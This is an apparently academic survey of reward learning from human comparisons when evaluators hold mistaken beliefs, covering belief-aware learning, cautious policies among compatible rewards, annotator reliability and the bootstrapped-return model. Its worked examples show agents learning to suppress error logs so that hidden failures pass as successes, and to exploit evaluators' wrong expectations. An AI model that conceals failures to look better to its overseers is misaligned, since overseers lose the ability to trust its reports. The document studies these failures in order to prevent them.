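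The two failures cancel, leaving the value of Python. If Python is worth v, the right-hand side is (v − 1) − (−1) + 0 = v. The learner can therefore compute the return of stopping from logs that nobody could misread. The only unknown left in the ambiguous log is then the return of the quiet success, and the log's value determines it as long as the trust isn't zero.

The same formula holds in the CUDA example, but it doesn't help there because the empty log is itself ambiguous. So whether belief-aware learning works can depend on what one other log shows.

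It also depends on the evaluator's values adding up over states. Suppose the evaluator thinks that trying NumPy before Python is a foolish mistake, and scores a failure there as −3 points instead of −1. The formula then makes stopping after Python look 2 points better than it is. With a trust of 0.5, the learner compensates by valuing the quiet success at 3 instead of 5. Stopping now appears to be worth 2 points, the verbose installation 1.5 and the default installation only 1, so the agent stops after Python. The fitted model reproduces every choice probability exactly, so the data would not reveal the error. A designer could avoid it by treating the early failure as a separate state with its own reward, but then the two failures would no longer cancel and the ambiguity would return. The information that resolves the NumPy example therefore comes partly from the evaluator and partly from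 the assumption that values add up over states.

Timing can also remove ambiguity. Lang and colleagues describe two hidden states that look identical but tend to last for different lengths of time. The evaluator assigns the two states probabilities of 1 − p and p after a gap of one step, and equal probabilities after a gap of two steps. Each gap yields a different weighted average of the same two rewards, so the learner can solve for both unless p is one half. The example makes the generous assumption that the evaluator knows the agent's policy, but the mechanism is the same as in the installer example, where the evaluator's unequal suspicions remove ambiguity.

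### When the observations are only noisy

Another small example from Lang and colleagues shows how completely the reward can be recovered when observations are noisy. An agent has two actions, a and b, with rewards −1 and 2. The evaluator sees the correct action with probability 2/3 and the other action otherwise. They initially consider both actions equally likely, so after seeing an action they believe with probability 2/3 that the agent took it. Seeing a is therefore worth 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0 to them, and seeing b is worth 1. With β = 1, they prefer an observed a to an observed b 27% of the time.

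If nobody recorded what the evaluator saw, the learner can measure only how often they chose when the true actions were a and b. That rate is 42%, because the evaluator sometimes misread one action or both:

4/9 × 0.27 + 4/9 × 0.50 + 1/9 × 0.73 = 0.42.

The first term covers the case where they read both correctly, the second where they misread one and had to choose between two things that looked alike, and the third where they misread both. A naive learner would convert 42% directly into a gap of 0.31 points. A learner given the error rates first recovers the 27%, which gives a gap of 1 point between the two appearances, and then inverts B. Each appearance mixes the two rewards in proportions of 2/3 and 1/3, so the gap between appearances is one third of the gap between rewards, which makes the true gap 3 points.

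Here the learner can recover the true reward up to an additive constant, but it needs more data to do so, because scaling a measured gap of 0.31 up to 3 also magnifies any error in the measured rates. The theorem doesn't account for this because it assumes unlimited comparisons.

### When a compatible return is worse than the naive one

Using a correct belief model can do harm, as Lang and colleagues show with an example of three actions. Actions a and b look identical to the evaluator and are both worth 0, while c looks different and is worth 1. With even odds between a and b, naive learning gives each their average of 0, which happens to be right for both, and the agent chooses c.

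In belief-aware learning, the comparisons depend only on the average of a and b, so the learner may assign 2 to a and −2 to b without changing any comparison. The agent then chooses a and earns one point less than it would have with naive learning. Lang and colleagues give a related example with three actions, two of which look alike to the evaluator. They show that whatever the true rewards are, some return function compatible with the comparisons ranks a particular one of the look-alike actions first, even if it is the worst of the three.

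The counterexample rules out a guarantee that this won't happen, but it doesn't show that it will happen often. Naive learning gives look-alikes equal values, which is correct here because they are equally good, but wrong for skipping CUDA and hiding a failure. Putting B in the likelihood removes a false assumption about what the evaluator saw. That assumption also happened to break ties among compatible returns, so without it the learner needs another way to choose among them.

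### Choosing cautiously among compatible returns

The learner could look for a policy that does acceptably well under every return consistent with the feedback, without identifying which return is the true one. Lang and colleagues mention acting conservatively as a direction for later work, and several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop versions of the idea, but none of those papers models an evaluator's mistaken beliefs.

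Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, treat the problem in general form. For each possible decision, they compute the largest loss that any reward compatible with the feedback would assign to it, then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest. Most methods instead pick an arbitrary compatible reward and treat it as the true one. The worst-case loss of the chosen decision measures how uninformative the feedback is for that decision. If it is too large, the designer has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee. This measure is useful even when the choice itself changes little, because the designer can see from a large loss that the data don't support the decision.

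The Rob-ReL algorithm only estimates how much better one policy is than another. It finds the largest and smallest differences that the compatible rewards allow and reports the midpoint. In a toy experiment with a simulated person, six pieces of feedback left the difference anywhere between −0.62 and 1.02. Rob-ReL reported 0.2, with an error guaranteed to be at most 0.82, and the true difference was 0.39. Using an arbitrary compatible reward would have guaranteed only an error of at most 1.64. Because the range includes zero, Rob-ReL could not determine which policy the person preferred.

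Lazzati and Metelli restrict every reward to lie between 0 and 1. The ambiguity in the theorem has no such limit, since any multiple of a member of ker B ∩ im Γ is also a member. A policy's regret is the amount by which it falls short of the best policy. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) shows that without a bound on the set of compatible rewards, there are problems in which every policy has infinite worst-case regret. The installer example is one of them. Raising the reward of the silenced success far enough makes the regret of every policy other than always suppressing errors arbitrarily large, and lowering it far enough does the same for suppression.

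Maximizing the worst-case return, instead of minimizing regret, does give an answer in the installer example, but an odd one. Trying CUDA before the drivers with open logging always fails and is worth −5 under every compatible return. Every other pure policy can look arbitrarily bad. The best worst case comes from a mixture in which the agent skips CUDA 20% of the time, logs openly 40% of the time and suppresses errors 40% of the time. Its average return is 2.8 under every compatible return, because the shifts in the two free splits cancel. These are the same proportions that the Bayesian evaluator expected of the agent when their suspicion came out at 0.5. The match holds in general. A Bayesian evaluator's beliefs, averaged over the logs they expect to see, equal what they expected of the agent, so a change that averages to zero under every row of B also averages to zero over the expected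 behaviour. Maximizing the worst-case return therefore leads the agent to behave as the evaluator expected, which here includes hiding errors and earns 2.8 when open logging would earn 3.5.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies the related problem of agents that learn the wrong goal in training, also criticizes maximizing worst-case return. It finds that this approach can still produce such agents, and argues for minimizing regret instead. In the installer example, however, minimizing regret doesn't favour any choice unless a bound is imposed.

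Outside knowledge can bound the returns. If the learner knew each return to within less than 1 point, open logging would have the best worst case. With a margin of 2 points, the cautious choice is again the 40/40/20 mixture. So caution works well here only if the designer already knows the returns fairly accurately.

Work on language models usually takes a softer approach and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives several such methods from one formula. If the learner's uncertainty about a reward follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the pessimistic reward is

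μ − σ² / (2λ),

where λ is the weight of the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) instead takes the lowest of several separately estimated rewards.

A penalty of this kind could discourage the installer from concealing errors, because it applies to hidden failures, whose returns are uncertain, but not to open ones. Suppose we subtract u points from the naive value of every trajectory whose return the comparisons don't determine. Both kinds of success lose u, as do skipping and the hidden failure, but the open failure loses nothing. Suppressing errors now averages 4.5 − u and open logging 3.5 − 0.5u, so open logging wins once u exceeds 2. This seems to be the best argument for caution in this setting. But the penalty can also be too large. Above u = 17, the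 certain −5 from trying CUDA before the drivers with open logging scores higher than anything else the agent could do.

Choosing u is difficult because penalties normally come from estimates of statistical uncertainty, which shrinks as data accumulate, while ambiguity stays the same size. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* makes a similar distinction for a learner whose own beliefs are inexact. Its error bound has three terms, and only the first vanishes with more comparisons. The second depends on the learner's model of the hidden states, and the third accounts for the bias that regularization introduces when the comparisons carry too little information about some features.

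Training several reward models and measuring their disagreement doesn't solve this. With even odds, training changes the estimated rewards for the two kinds of success by the same amount, so the difference between them keeps its starting value. The models then disagree about that difference only because of their random starting values. If they all start at zero, they will show no disagreement, even though the data contain no evidence about the difference.

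Guarantees based on coverage have a similar gap. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proves that its method finds a good policy if the rewards are bounded, the true reward is among those the model can represent, and the data cover some good policy well. In the installer example, evaluators can't tell from the success message which command produced it, however well the data cover open logging.

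Two further kinds of comparison would remove the ambiguity altogether. An evaluator who sees the full terminal session could compare an open success with a silenced one, and a skipped installation with a hidden failure. Each kind determines one of the two free splits. If evaluators can see full sessions for even a small share of the comparisons, collecting these comparisons is probably a better use of effort than tuning a penalty, because they provide evidence about the evaluator's values, which would otherwise have to be guessed.

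## Experiments with simulated evaluators and annotators of limited knowledge

Lang and colleagues tested belief-aware learning on their two software examples, using a program as the evaluator. Belief-aware learning found the best policy in three of four settings, and naive learning found it in none. Other researchers have since used more realistic evaluators, but they tested different corrections or different kinds of belief.

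### Four settings with a simulated evaluator

The simulated evaluator follows the choice formula exactly. For each pair of logs, the program computes the probability that the evaluator would prefer one to the other, and gives the learner that probability instead of a single choice. This removes sampling error, which would otherwise be serious because some choices are very rare.

The CUDA example has eight possible trajectories, which make 28 pairs. The reward model assigns one number to each state. Lang and colleagues fitted it by logistic regression, adjusting the numbers until the predicted choice probabilities matched the given ones. The belief-aware learner uses the same matrix B that generated the choices. Value iteration, a standard method for computing the best policy when the environment's rules are known, then finds the policy with the highest learned reward. For each training, all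 ten runs produced the same policy.

In the results table, suspicion again refers to hidden failures and trust to quiet successes. The last column is calculated from the returns given earlier.

| Setting | Learner | What the agent does after the first package | Average overestimation | Average underestimation | True return lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, success 50%, suspicion 0.5 | Naive | Installs with errors suppressed | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
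| | Belief-aware | Installs with errors suppressed | 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| CUDA, success 10%, suspicion 0.9 | Naive | Installs with open logging | 0 | 0 | 3.5 |
| | Belief-aware | Stops | 0 | 5.4 | 0 |
| NumPy, success 50%, trust 0.9 | Naive | Stops | 4.5 | 0 | 2.0 |
| | Belief-aware | Default installation | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| NumPy, success 50%, trust 0.1 | Naive | Verbose installation | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
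| | Belief-aware | Default installation | 0 | 2.25 | 0 |

The naive agent that stops after Python shows both failures. It inflates its apparent performance, and it also meets the definition of overjustification, because under the best policy the evaluator slightly underestimates the agent, and stopping removes that error but lowers the true return.

Wherever belief-aware learning succeeds, the evaluator underestimates the agent. In the second setting, the agent rightly stops after installing the drivers, but its log looks worse to the evaluator than that of the naive agent, whose further installation attempts are bound to fail. A company that relied on this evaluator to choose between the two agents would therefore pick the naive one. It would make the same choice in both NumPy settings, since naive learning maximizes how good the logs look. Lang and colleagues could tell which agent was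 better only because they had specified the true returns themselves.

They also varied the penalty and the evaluator's beliefs more widely, but only for naive learning. In the CUDA example, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. The NumPy example had four exceptions, where the agent chose the verbose installation although the theory predicted it would stop. This is probably because the theory assumes that naive learning arrives at G_obs, which the reward model cannot represent here. No assignment of rewards to states can both give stopping after Python its inflated value and keep the unambiguous logs at their correct values.

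### One failure and one lucky success

In both NumPy settings the comparisons determine the return completely, so belief-aware learning should succeed with enough training, and it did. In both CUDA settings the comparisons leave some ambiguity about the return. Belief-aware learning failed in the first, which Lang and colleagues attribute to this ambiguity, and succeeded in the second, which they attribute to luck.

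Such luck could come from how the reward function is trained. Suppose training starts every state's reward at zero, uses plain gradient descent, and assumes an evaluator who considers the two kinds of success equally likely. It then ends at the reward function with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit the comparisons perfectly. With the open failure fixed at −4, that gives the following returns.

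| | True return | Learned with suspicion 0.5 | Learned with suspicion 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installed | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA skipped | 1 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Open failure | −4 | −4 | −4 |
| Hidden failure | −5 | −3.1 | −5.1 |

With even odds, the learner spreads the silent log's low value over both explanations. A hidden failure then looks better than an open one, and suppressing errors averages 3.9 against 3.5 for open logging. With a suspicion of 0.9, the learner correctly assigns nearly all of the low value to the hidden failure. Skipping keeps a high value, so the agent stops. The calculation reproduces both observed policies, although the experiment used a different optimizer, Adam, which need not reach exactly these numbers.

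The success still depends on where training starts. Returns of −4.2 for the hidden failure and −6.2 for skipping fit the suspicious evaluator's choices just as well, and an agent trained on them would attempt the hopeless installation. So "luck" seems a fair description, though success is more likely with suspicious evaluators. By the same calculation, if installation succeeds half the time, belief-aware learning switches to open logging once the suspicion exceeds about 0.58, whereas naive learning needs 0.83. Below 0.58, knowing the evaluator's beliefs exactly would not stop the agent from hiding errors.

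Four settings are too few to estimate how often belief-aware learning helps, and Lang and colleagues present them only as a proof of concept. Two of the successes confirm what the theory already implied. But the experiment shows that the correction can be trained by ordinary methods and that the remaining ambiguity causes failures even in a problem with seven states.

### Adjusting for an annotator's reliability

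Another correction models how far to trust the feedback, without modeling the evaluator's beliefs. Reward models for language models often give too much weight to an answer's length or its agreement with the user, and too little to whether it is correct. *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 ICML workshop paper, attributes much of this to annotators who lack the knowledge or time to judge the answers. It adjusts the Bradley-Terry formula for how well an annotator's feedback is expected to match their true preferences.

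In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted preference models gave factuality more weight than existing methods did. The abstract does not give the form of the adjustment or the size of the increase. The result is encouraging because it concerns language models rather than a toy installer, but it does not yet show that the resulting system behaves better.

Several related papers use simple adjustments for annotator reliability. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) replaces β in the Boltzmann formula with a reliability factor θ, where θ = 1 describes an ideal annotator and θ = 0 one who labels at random. *Finding the Signal in the Spam* learns each worker's competence together with the rewards. *Trust, Don’t Trust, or Flip* (2026) learns a trust parameter for each expert and reverses the expert's judgments when the parameter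 is negative, which is useful if the expert is systematically wrong.

Xu, Ye and colleagues instead give each comparison its own probability of having been flipped. If a label is flipped with probability ε, the learner expects to see ξ preferred with probability

(1 − ε) · σ(G(ξ) − G(ξ′)) + ε · σ(G(ξ′) − G(ξ)).

These methods suit annotators who are careless, tired or hostile, and they don't require a model of what the annotators believed. They are less suited to an evaluator who carefully reads a misleading log. In the installer example with a suspicion of 0.5, the silent log looks 2 points better to the evaluator than the error message. If the agent skipped CUDA, the true gap is 5 points in the same direction, so the correct factor is θ = 2/5 = 0.4. If the agent hid a failure, the true gap is 1 point in the opposite direction, so θ should be 2/(−1) = −2.

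A model of the same person reading the same two logs therefore needs two different reliability factors, depending on events the person could not see. A separate factor for each comparison could fix this, but it would have to equal the believed gap divided by the true gap, and the true gap is what the learner has to estimate. Belief-aware learning avoids this circularity because it requires knowing what the evaluator believed, but not how wrong the belief was.

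If an evaluator approves a clip because a robot hand hovering in front of the camera appears to be grasping an object, down-weighting would mostly ignore the approval. Flipping it would teach the robot that hovering is worse than the behavior in the other clip, which may be true, but would teach it nothing about grasping. Belief-aware learning would credit the approval to grasping, but would need other comparisons to learn that hovering is worthless if the evaluator was certain that they saw a grasp.

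### Annotators who cannot tell which answer is correct

Limited knowledge can also be written as a belief. Suppose an annotator values a correct answer 4 points more than an incorrect one, and a polished answer 1 point more than a clumsy one. They can see the polish, but they are poor at checking facts. They give a 60% probability that the correct answer is correct and a 40% probability that the incorrect one is. The difference in factuality is then worth only

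(0.6 − 0.4) × 4 = 0.8 points

in their comparison, while the difference in polish is still worth 1. A naive learner concludes that this person cares more about polish than truth, and will prefer a polished falsehood. This is much the same distortion that *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* describes.

A belief-aware learner that knows the 60% and 40% divides 0.8 by their difference, 0.2, and recovers the 4 points for factuality. It leaves the value of polish at 1, because the annotator saw polish correctly. A single reliability factor can't do this, because setting θ to 0.2 raises factuality to 4 but also raises polish to 5, so the polished falsehood still scores higher.

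Down-weighting works better when some annotators can check the facts, because their comparisons then dominate and the learner recovers values close to theirs. If no annotator can tell which answer is correct, there are no better judgments to give more weight. Belief-aware learning can still use the weak signal in the 60/40 beliefs, but it has to multiply the measured factuality gap by five, which also multiplies any error in that gap by five. At 50/50 there is no signal, so neither method learns anything about the value of truth.

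### When evaluators disagree

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) treats disagreement among three simulated annotators as a warning. The first gives stable ratings close to the true value. The second, like a partly deceived supervisor, gives moderately good ratings to states designed as traps, and the third rates those states erratically. The program computes the standard deviation of the ratings for each state and action, and the agent discounts states where the ratings diverge.

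In the installer example, three evaluators with suspicions of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 would value the silent log at −0.2, −2 and −3.8. A discount for disagreement would make this log less attractive, and open logging would win if the discount were large enough. A belief-aware learner that knows the three suspicions could do more. If the evaluators share the same values, the first and third give

0.8 × a + 0.2 × h = −0.2 and 0.2 × a + 0.8 × h = −3.8,

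where a is the return of skipping CUDA and h that of a hidden failure. The only solution is a = 1 and h = −5, the true values. The disagreement therefore supplies the information that was missing when every evaluator had the same suspicion.

Both methods fail when the evaluators all have the same suspicion. If all three have a suspicion of 0.5, for example, the discount is zero because they agree, and the belief-aware learner again has one equation with two unknowns. Recruiting evaluators with different expectations, or giving them different background information, would probably help belief-aware learning, as long as the learner knows how their beliefs differ.

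### Tests since 2024

A search for work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment, with language models or people, that trains on the same feedback both with and without a model of the evaluator's beliefs. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experiments, which study what evaluators believe about an agent's abilities. The evaluators see each clip in full but may be wrong about how well the trained agent will perform.

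Their simulation uses a grid of 49 squares with a goal worth 200 points, two cliff squares worth −200 and a cost of 1 point for entering any other square. The agent sometimes moves at random, however well it is trained. A simulated evaluator judges 100 random trajectories while assuming some rate of random moves, which may be wrong. The agent then learns directly from these preferences. Its average returns were:

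| Rate the evaluator assumes | Actual rate 0 | Actual rate 0.1 | Actual rate 0.3 | Actual rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The agent does best in three of the four columns when the evaluator's belief about its slip rate is correct. The exception is an actual rate of 0.1, where the agent does better if the evaluator wrongly assumes that it never slips. At 0.3 the advantage of the correct belief is small, and the 95% confidence intervals of the top two results overlap slightly. When an agent slips often and the evaluator underestimates this, the agent learns to walk close to the cliffs and often falls off.

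The learner in this experiment never receives the evaluator's belief, so the table shows how much harm a wrong belief does but not how much of it the learner could undo by accounting for that belief. Dandekar and colleagues aim to make evaluators' beliefs more accurate, for instance by showing them how the current agent performs. Belief-aware learning would instead take the beliefs as they are and account for them when inferring the reward.

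They also ran a study with 259 people, recruited online and divided at random into three groups. One group first watched a simulated self-driving car obey the traffic laws and overtake safely, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and the third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips, each showing a faster drive and a more cautious one, with only legal driving in all of them.

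Participants who had watched the crashes favoured the cautious drives more than those who had watched the safe driving did (p = 0.015). If we pick one person at random from each group, the one who watched the crashes is 31 percentage points more likely to have given the more cautious answers than the less cautious ones. Dandekar and colleagues call this a small effect. Neither group differed significantly from participants who had watched no video.

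The study supports the premise that people's comparisons depend on beliefs about things the clips do not show. The evidence is modest, because attention and quality checks removed 113 of the 259 participants and the main analysis used only answers given with extremely high confidence. Nobody trained a reward model on these preferences, so the study can't show whether modelling the beliefs would have led to a better driver.

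### What a direct test would need

Only Lang and colleagues have compared the two learners directly. Their evaluator was a formula, and the learner was given the evaluator's exact beliefs. A test with people would need tasks where the researchers know what happened and the evaluators do not. Guo and colleagues' broken-tool tasks would be a natural starting point, because the full record shows whether an agent concealed a failure.

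Researchers could let people compare the agents' final reports, train one reward model naively and another with a belief model, and score the resulting agents on the full records. They shouldn't score the agents by asking the same people which one they prefer, because that would favour the naive agent, as it would in the installer example. Adding a third reward model that only gives less weight to less reliable judgments would show whether modelling beliefs has any further benefit.

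Measuring the beliefs would be the hardest part. Asking people how likely it is that a report conceals a failure could make them more suspicious and change their choices. One group could make the comparisons while another stated its beliefs, but the learner would then have to apply an average belief to people whose beliefs may differ widely.

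## Beliefs about what happens after the observed segment ends

Evaluators can see everything in a clip and still not see the outcome, because the clip ends too early. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds, and few tasks finish that quickly. Someone comparing a few moves from each of two chess games will probably pick the moves that seem to lead to a win, although neither clip shows one. The choice then depends on the evaluator's belief about how each game will continue, and that belief may be wrong.

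A row of the belief matrix could represent the evaluator's belief about what happens after a clip ends by spreading its weight over all the trajectories that begin with the clip. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) replaces the row with a single number, the return the evaluator expects from the state in which the clip ends. The learner can infer these numbers from the same comparisons it uses to infer the reward.

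### Three ways to score a clip

A clip has states s_0, s_1, …, s_T, and the agent takes an action a_t in every state except the last. The reward r(s, a) is what action a in state s is worth to the evaluator, apart from its later consequences. Each of the three models scores every clip and applies the sigmoid σ to the difference between two clips' scores to get the probability that the evaluator chooses one over the other. The sums run over all the actions in the clip.

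| Model | Score of a clip |
|---|---|
| Partial return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) |
| Cumulative advantage | Σ A(s_t, a_t), where A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V*(s) |
| Bootstrapped return | Σ r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T) |

Partial return is the usual choice. It counts only what happens in the clip, so the evaluator's beliefs about the future play no part.

In the second formula, Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then acting optimally, and V*(s) is the expected return from acting optimally from the start. The advantage A is therefore zero for the best action and negative for any other. The regret is −A, the expected return the agent loses by choosing action a.

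The V in the bootstrapped return is the value the evaluator expects after the segment ends. This expectation may be inaccurate, and it doesn't have to assume that the agent will act well.

The regret model came first. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) illustrates a problem with partial return by comparing two clips of a speeding car. In one, the car heads for a brick wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the other, the car avoids a crash with only a scrape. Partial return favours the first clip because only the scrape is penalised.

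The researchers also tested the models on people, who learned a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, with rewards given in dollars, and then compared pairs of clips. After excluding participants who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The average prediction error, measured as cross-entropy loss, was 0.57 for the regret model and 0.62 for the partial return model, compared with 0.69 for guessing. When the difference in partial return was held constant, people still tended to prefer the clip in which the agent's prospects improved more. This is good evidence that people look beyond the end of a clip, though the regret model left much of their behaviour unexplained.

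The regret model assumes that evaluators can recognise optimal behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less true of people with less expertise. The assumption is also hard to rely on when the agent knows more than the evaluator.

### A blocked tunnel

Suppose a robot delivering a parcel reaches a junction. Entering a tunnel costs 2 points and entering a corridor costs 1. The corridor leads to the destination, and the rest of that route is worth 2 points, counting the delivery and the remaining costs. The evaluator believes the tunnel is a short cut and expects the rest of it to be worth 6 points. In fact the tunnel is blocked, and a robot that enters it gets stuck and earns nothing more.

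The evaluator compares two clips, each showing only the first move.

| | Tunnel | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −1 |
| What the evaluator expects to follow | 6 | 2 |
| Bootstrapped return | 4 | 1 |
| Advantage, given the evaluator's beliefs | 0 | −3 |
| True total return | −2 | 1 |

The tunnel clip is worse both in what it shows and in what would follow. But the evaluator thinks it is 3 points better and chooses it 95% of the time. The learner has the information that the tunnel is blocked, and we assume it already has the correct rewards for the corridor and everything beyond it. The reward it infers for entering the tunnel depends on the model it uses.

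A learner that assumes partial return attributes the whole 3-point gap to the first move. Entering the corridor is worth −1, so the learner assigns a value of 2 to entering the tunnel. The robot then drives into the blocked tunnel, because 2 is more than the corridor's total of 1.

A learner that assumes cumulative advantage makes a larger mistake. It assumes the evaluator also knows about the blockage, so it infers that they like the tunnel for its own sake. It values entering the tunnel at 4, because the tunnel leads nowhere and yet must be 3 points better than a corridor worth 1 in total.

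A learner that assumes bootstrapped return can't separate the reward from the evaluator's expectation using this comparison alone. It needs clips that end in the same state, because the expectation then cancels. For instance, the evaluator could compare the clip of the robot entering the tunnel with a still image of the robot already inside. The evaluator is equally optimistic about both, so the scores differ only by the 2-point penalty for entering, and the evaluator chooses the clip over the still image 12% of the time. The learner recovers the correct reward of −2. It can then use the original comparison to work out that the evaluator expects 4 points more from the tunnel than from the corridor. It plans with the reward and its own map, ignores the evaluator's expectation, and sends the robot down the corridor.

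### The Alignment Theorem

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this separation works in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the evaluator's preferences between infinite futures, including gambles over them. The second is that the evaluator imagines every clip continuing under the same policy and rules for how the environment behaves, and prefers one clip to another exactly when they would prefer the whole future that starts with it.

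The evaluator's imagined continuation can be wrong, but it must be the same for every clip that ends in the same state. The evaluator must also believe that the effects of any clip eventually fade, so the axiom as stated excludes an evaluator who thinks that one mistake could make things permanently worse. This is a serious restriction where safety is concerned. Marklund and Van Roy relax the axiom somewhat by adding fictitious states and actions, which lets the theorem cover an evaluator who ignores the future altogether, for whom V is zero everywhere.

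Given both axioms, the Alignment Theorem has two parts:

1. Some pair of functions (r, V) reproduces all the evaluator's preferences between clips through the bootstrapped return.
2. In every pair that does so, r ranks all infinite futures as the evaluator would.

To prove the first part, Marklund and Van Roy subtract from each reward the long-run average reward that the evaluator imagines. Because the effects of a clip fade, the remaining rewards have a finite expected sum. This sum is what the agent earns during the clip plus V, which depends only on the final state. The average is the same after every clip, so subtracting it doesn't change any preference.

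The second part uses clips that end in the same state, as in the tunnel example. If the evaluator never makes errors, comparisons of single moves reveal only the order of the rewards, but longer clips also reveal their spacing. If a long clip that repeats one move is about as good as an equally long clip with 60% best moves and 40% worst moves, the repeated move's reward lies 60% of the way from the worst to the best. So the learner can measure the size of a difference without the evaluator's errors, which it needs in the usual model, though errors still help when clips are short.

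The proof assumes that the evaluator can compare clips of any sequence of states and actions, including ones the environment could never produce, such as a robot that enters the tunnel and comes out in the corridor. Real recordings contain no such clips, so the theorem does not guarantee that a particular set of recordings is enough.

Even with every possible comparison, the theorem determines r only up to a positive scale factor and an additive constant. The constant has no effect when all futures are infinite, because it shifts them all equally. It can matter when the agent can end a task early, as Knox and colleagues had shown for partial return. If each step towards a goal has a reward of −1, adding 2 to every step's reward makes the agent avoid the goal forever. The theorem also does not identify why the evaluator holds particular expectations. A high V for the tunnel could come from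 a wrong map or from too much faith in the robot.

### Recovering one goal from two sets of beliefs

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated evaluators. Both wanted the robot to reach the top right corner and stay there, where it earned 1 point per step. The first evaluator understood the grid. The second believed that a robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, so it valued all the corners highly. Both chose between short random walks according to the bootstrapped return.

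The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. In a version that left out clips ending in the same state, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 for each square of a very small grid, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Multiplying the evaluator's expectations by 2, 4 or 8 slowed learning considerably, because the evaluator's choices then depended more on those expectations than on what the clip showed. Making all the clips end in the same state sped up learning again, especially when the expectations were large.

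This suggests collecting comparisons between clips that end in similar ways. But the simulated evaluators followed the assumed formula exactly, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a reward, not that people choose this way.

### When evaluators choose by another rule

The next table gives Marklund and Van Roy's conclusions about learners that assume the wrong model. "Yes" means that, with unlimited suitable data, the learned reward agrees with the evaluator's goals. For choices based on cumulative advantage, the learner also knows how the environment really behaves.

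| How the evaluator chooses | Learner assumes partial return | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, correct beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cumulative advantage, wrong beliefs | No | No | No |
| Bootstrapped return, correct or wrong beliefs | No | No | Yes |

Bootstrapped return does at least as well as the alternatives in every row. It handles evaluators who use partial return because it can set V to zero. A learner that assumes cumulative advantage fails with these evaluators because it treats their preference for higher immediate reward as evidence that an action is optimal. If leaving a good state gives slightly more reward than staying, the learner infers that leaving is optimal, even if the agent then ends up in a much worse state.

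The third row shows the main weakness of the bootstrapped model. Suppose the evaluator at the junction judges how well the robot chose but still believes in the short cut. They see nothing wrong with entering the tunnel, so they are indifferent between the clip of the robot entering and the still image of it inside. The learner infers a reward of 0 for the tunnel and −3 for the corridor, attributes none of the difference to V, and sends the robot into the tunnel. So the bootstrapped model tolerates wrong beliefs only if they affect the evaluator's choices through the clip's final state.

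An experiment could distinguish these two kinds of evaluator. Both choose the tunnel over the corridor 95% of the time, but one picks the clip over the still image 12% of the time and the other picks it 50% of the time.

### When a learner mistakes value for reward

Assuming that these choices reflect partial return can do great harm even if the evaluator's beliefs are correct. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows this in an example with three states. The agent normally waits in a common state worth 0, which it can leave with only a small probability at each step. When it leaves, it reaches an intermediate state worth −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal, which is worth M. From the goal it returns to the common state.

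If M is 100 and the chance of leaving the common state is 1%, the best policy earns about 0.97 points per step. An evaluator with correct beliefs values the intermediate state 97 points and the goal 99 points above the common state. The paper proves that a learner assuming partial return will mistake these values for rewards, up to a constant, if the evaluator compares single moves from the same starting state and the comparisons link all the states. The agent then stays in the intermediate state forever, because it gains 97 points per step under the learned reward. Under the true reward it loses 1 point per step, the worst possible result in this environment.

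Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case from a 2018 study, in which an agent learned to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder on the way to a key, but it stopped at the top and stayed there. They attribute this to the learned function giving high reward to promising states.

An earlier paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023), reached a more reassuring conclusion. If people choose by regret but the learner assumes they choose by partial return, the learner infers the advantage function. An agent that used the exact advantage function as its reward would still behave optimally.

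The two results differ because the advantage subtracts the value of the state in which a move starts. In the three-state example, an agent that stays in the intermediate state starts and ends with the same high value, so the two values cancel. Staying has an advantage of about −2, so an agent rewarded by advantage would move on. The safety of the usual method therefore depends partly on whether people judge how well the agent acted or how promising its situation is when the clip ends.

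The human data from 2022 do not show whether people subtract the value of the first state, because the main test combined the values of the first and last states into a single measure of improvement. Marklund and Van Roy note that adding a term for the starting state to their model would cover both possibilities. This seems worth doing, although the learner would have to estimate one more set of numbers.

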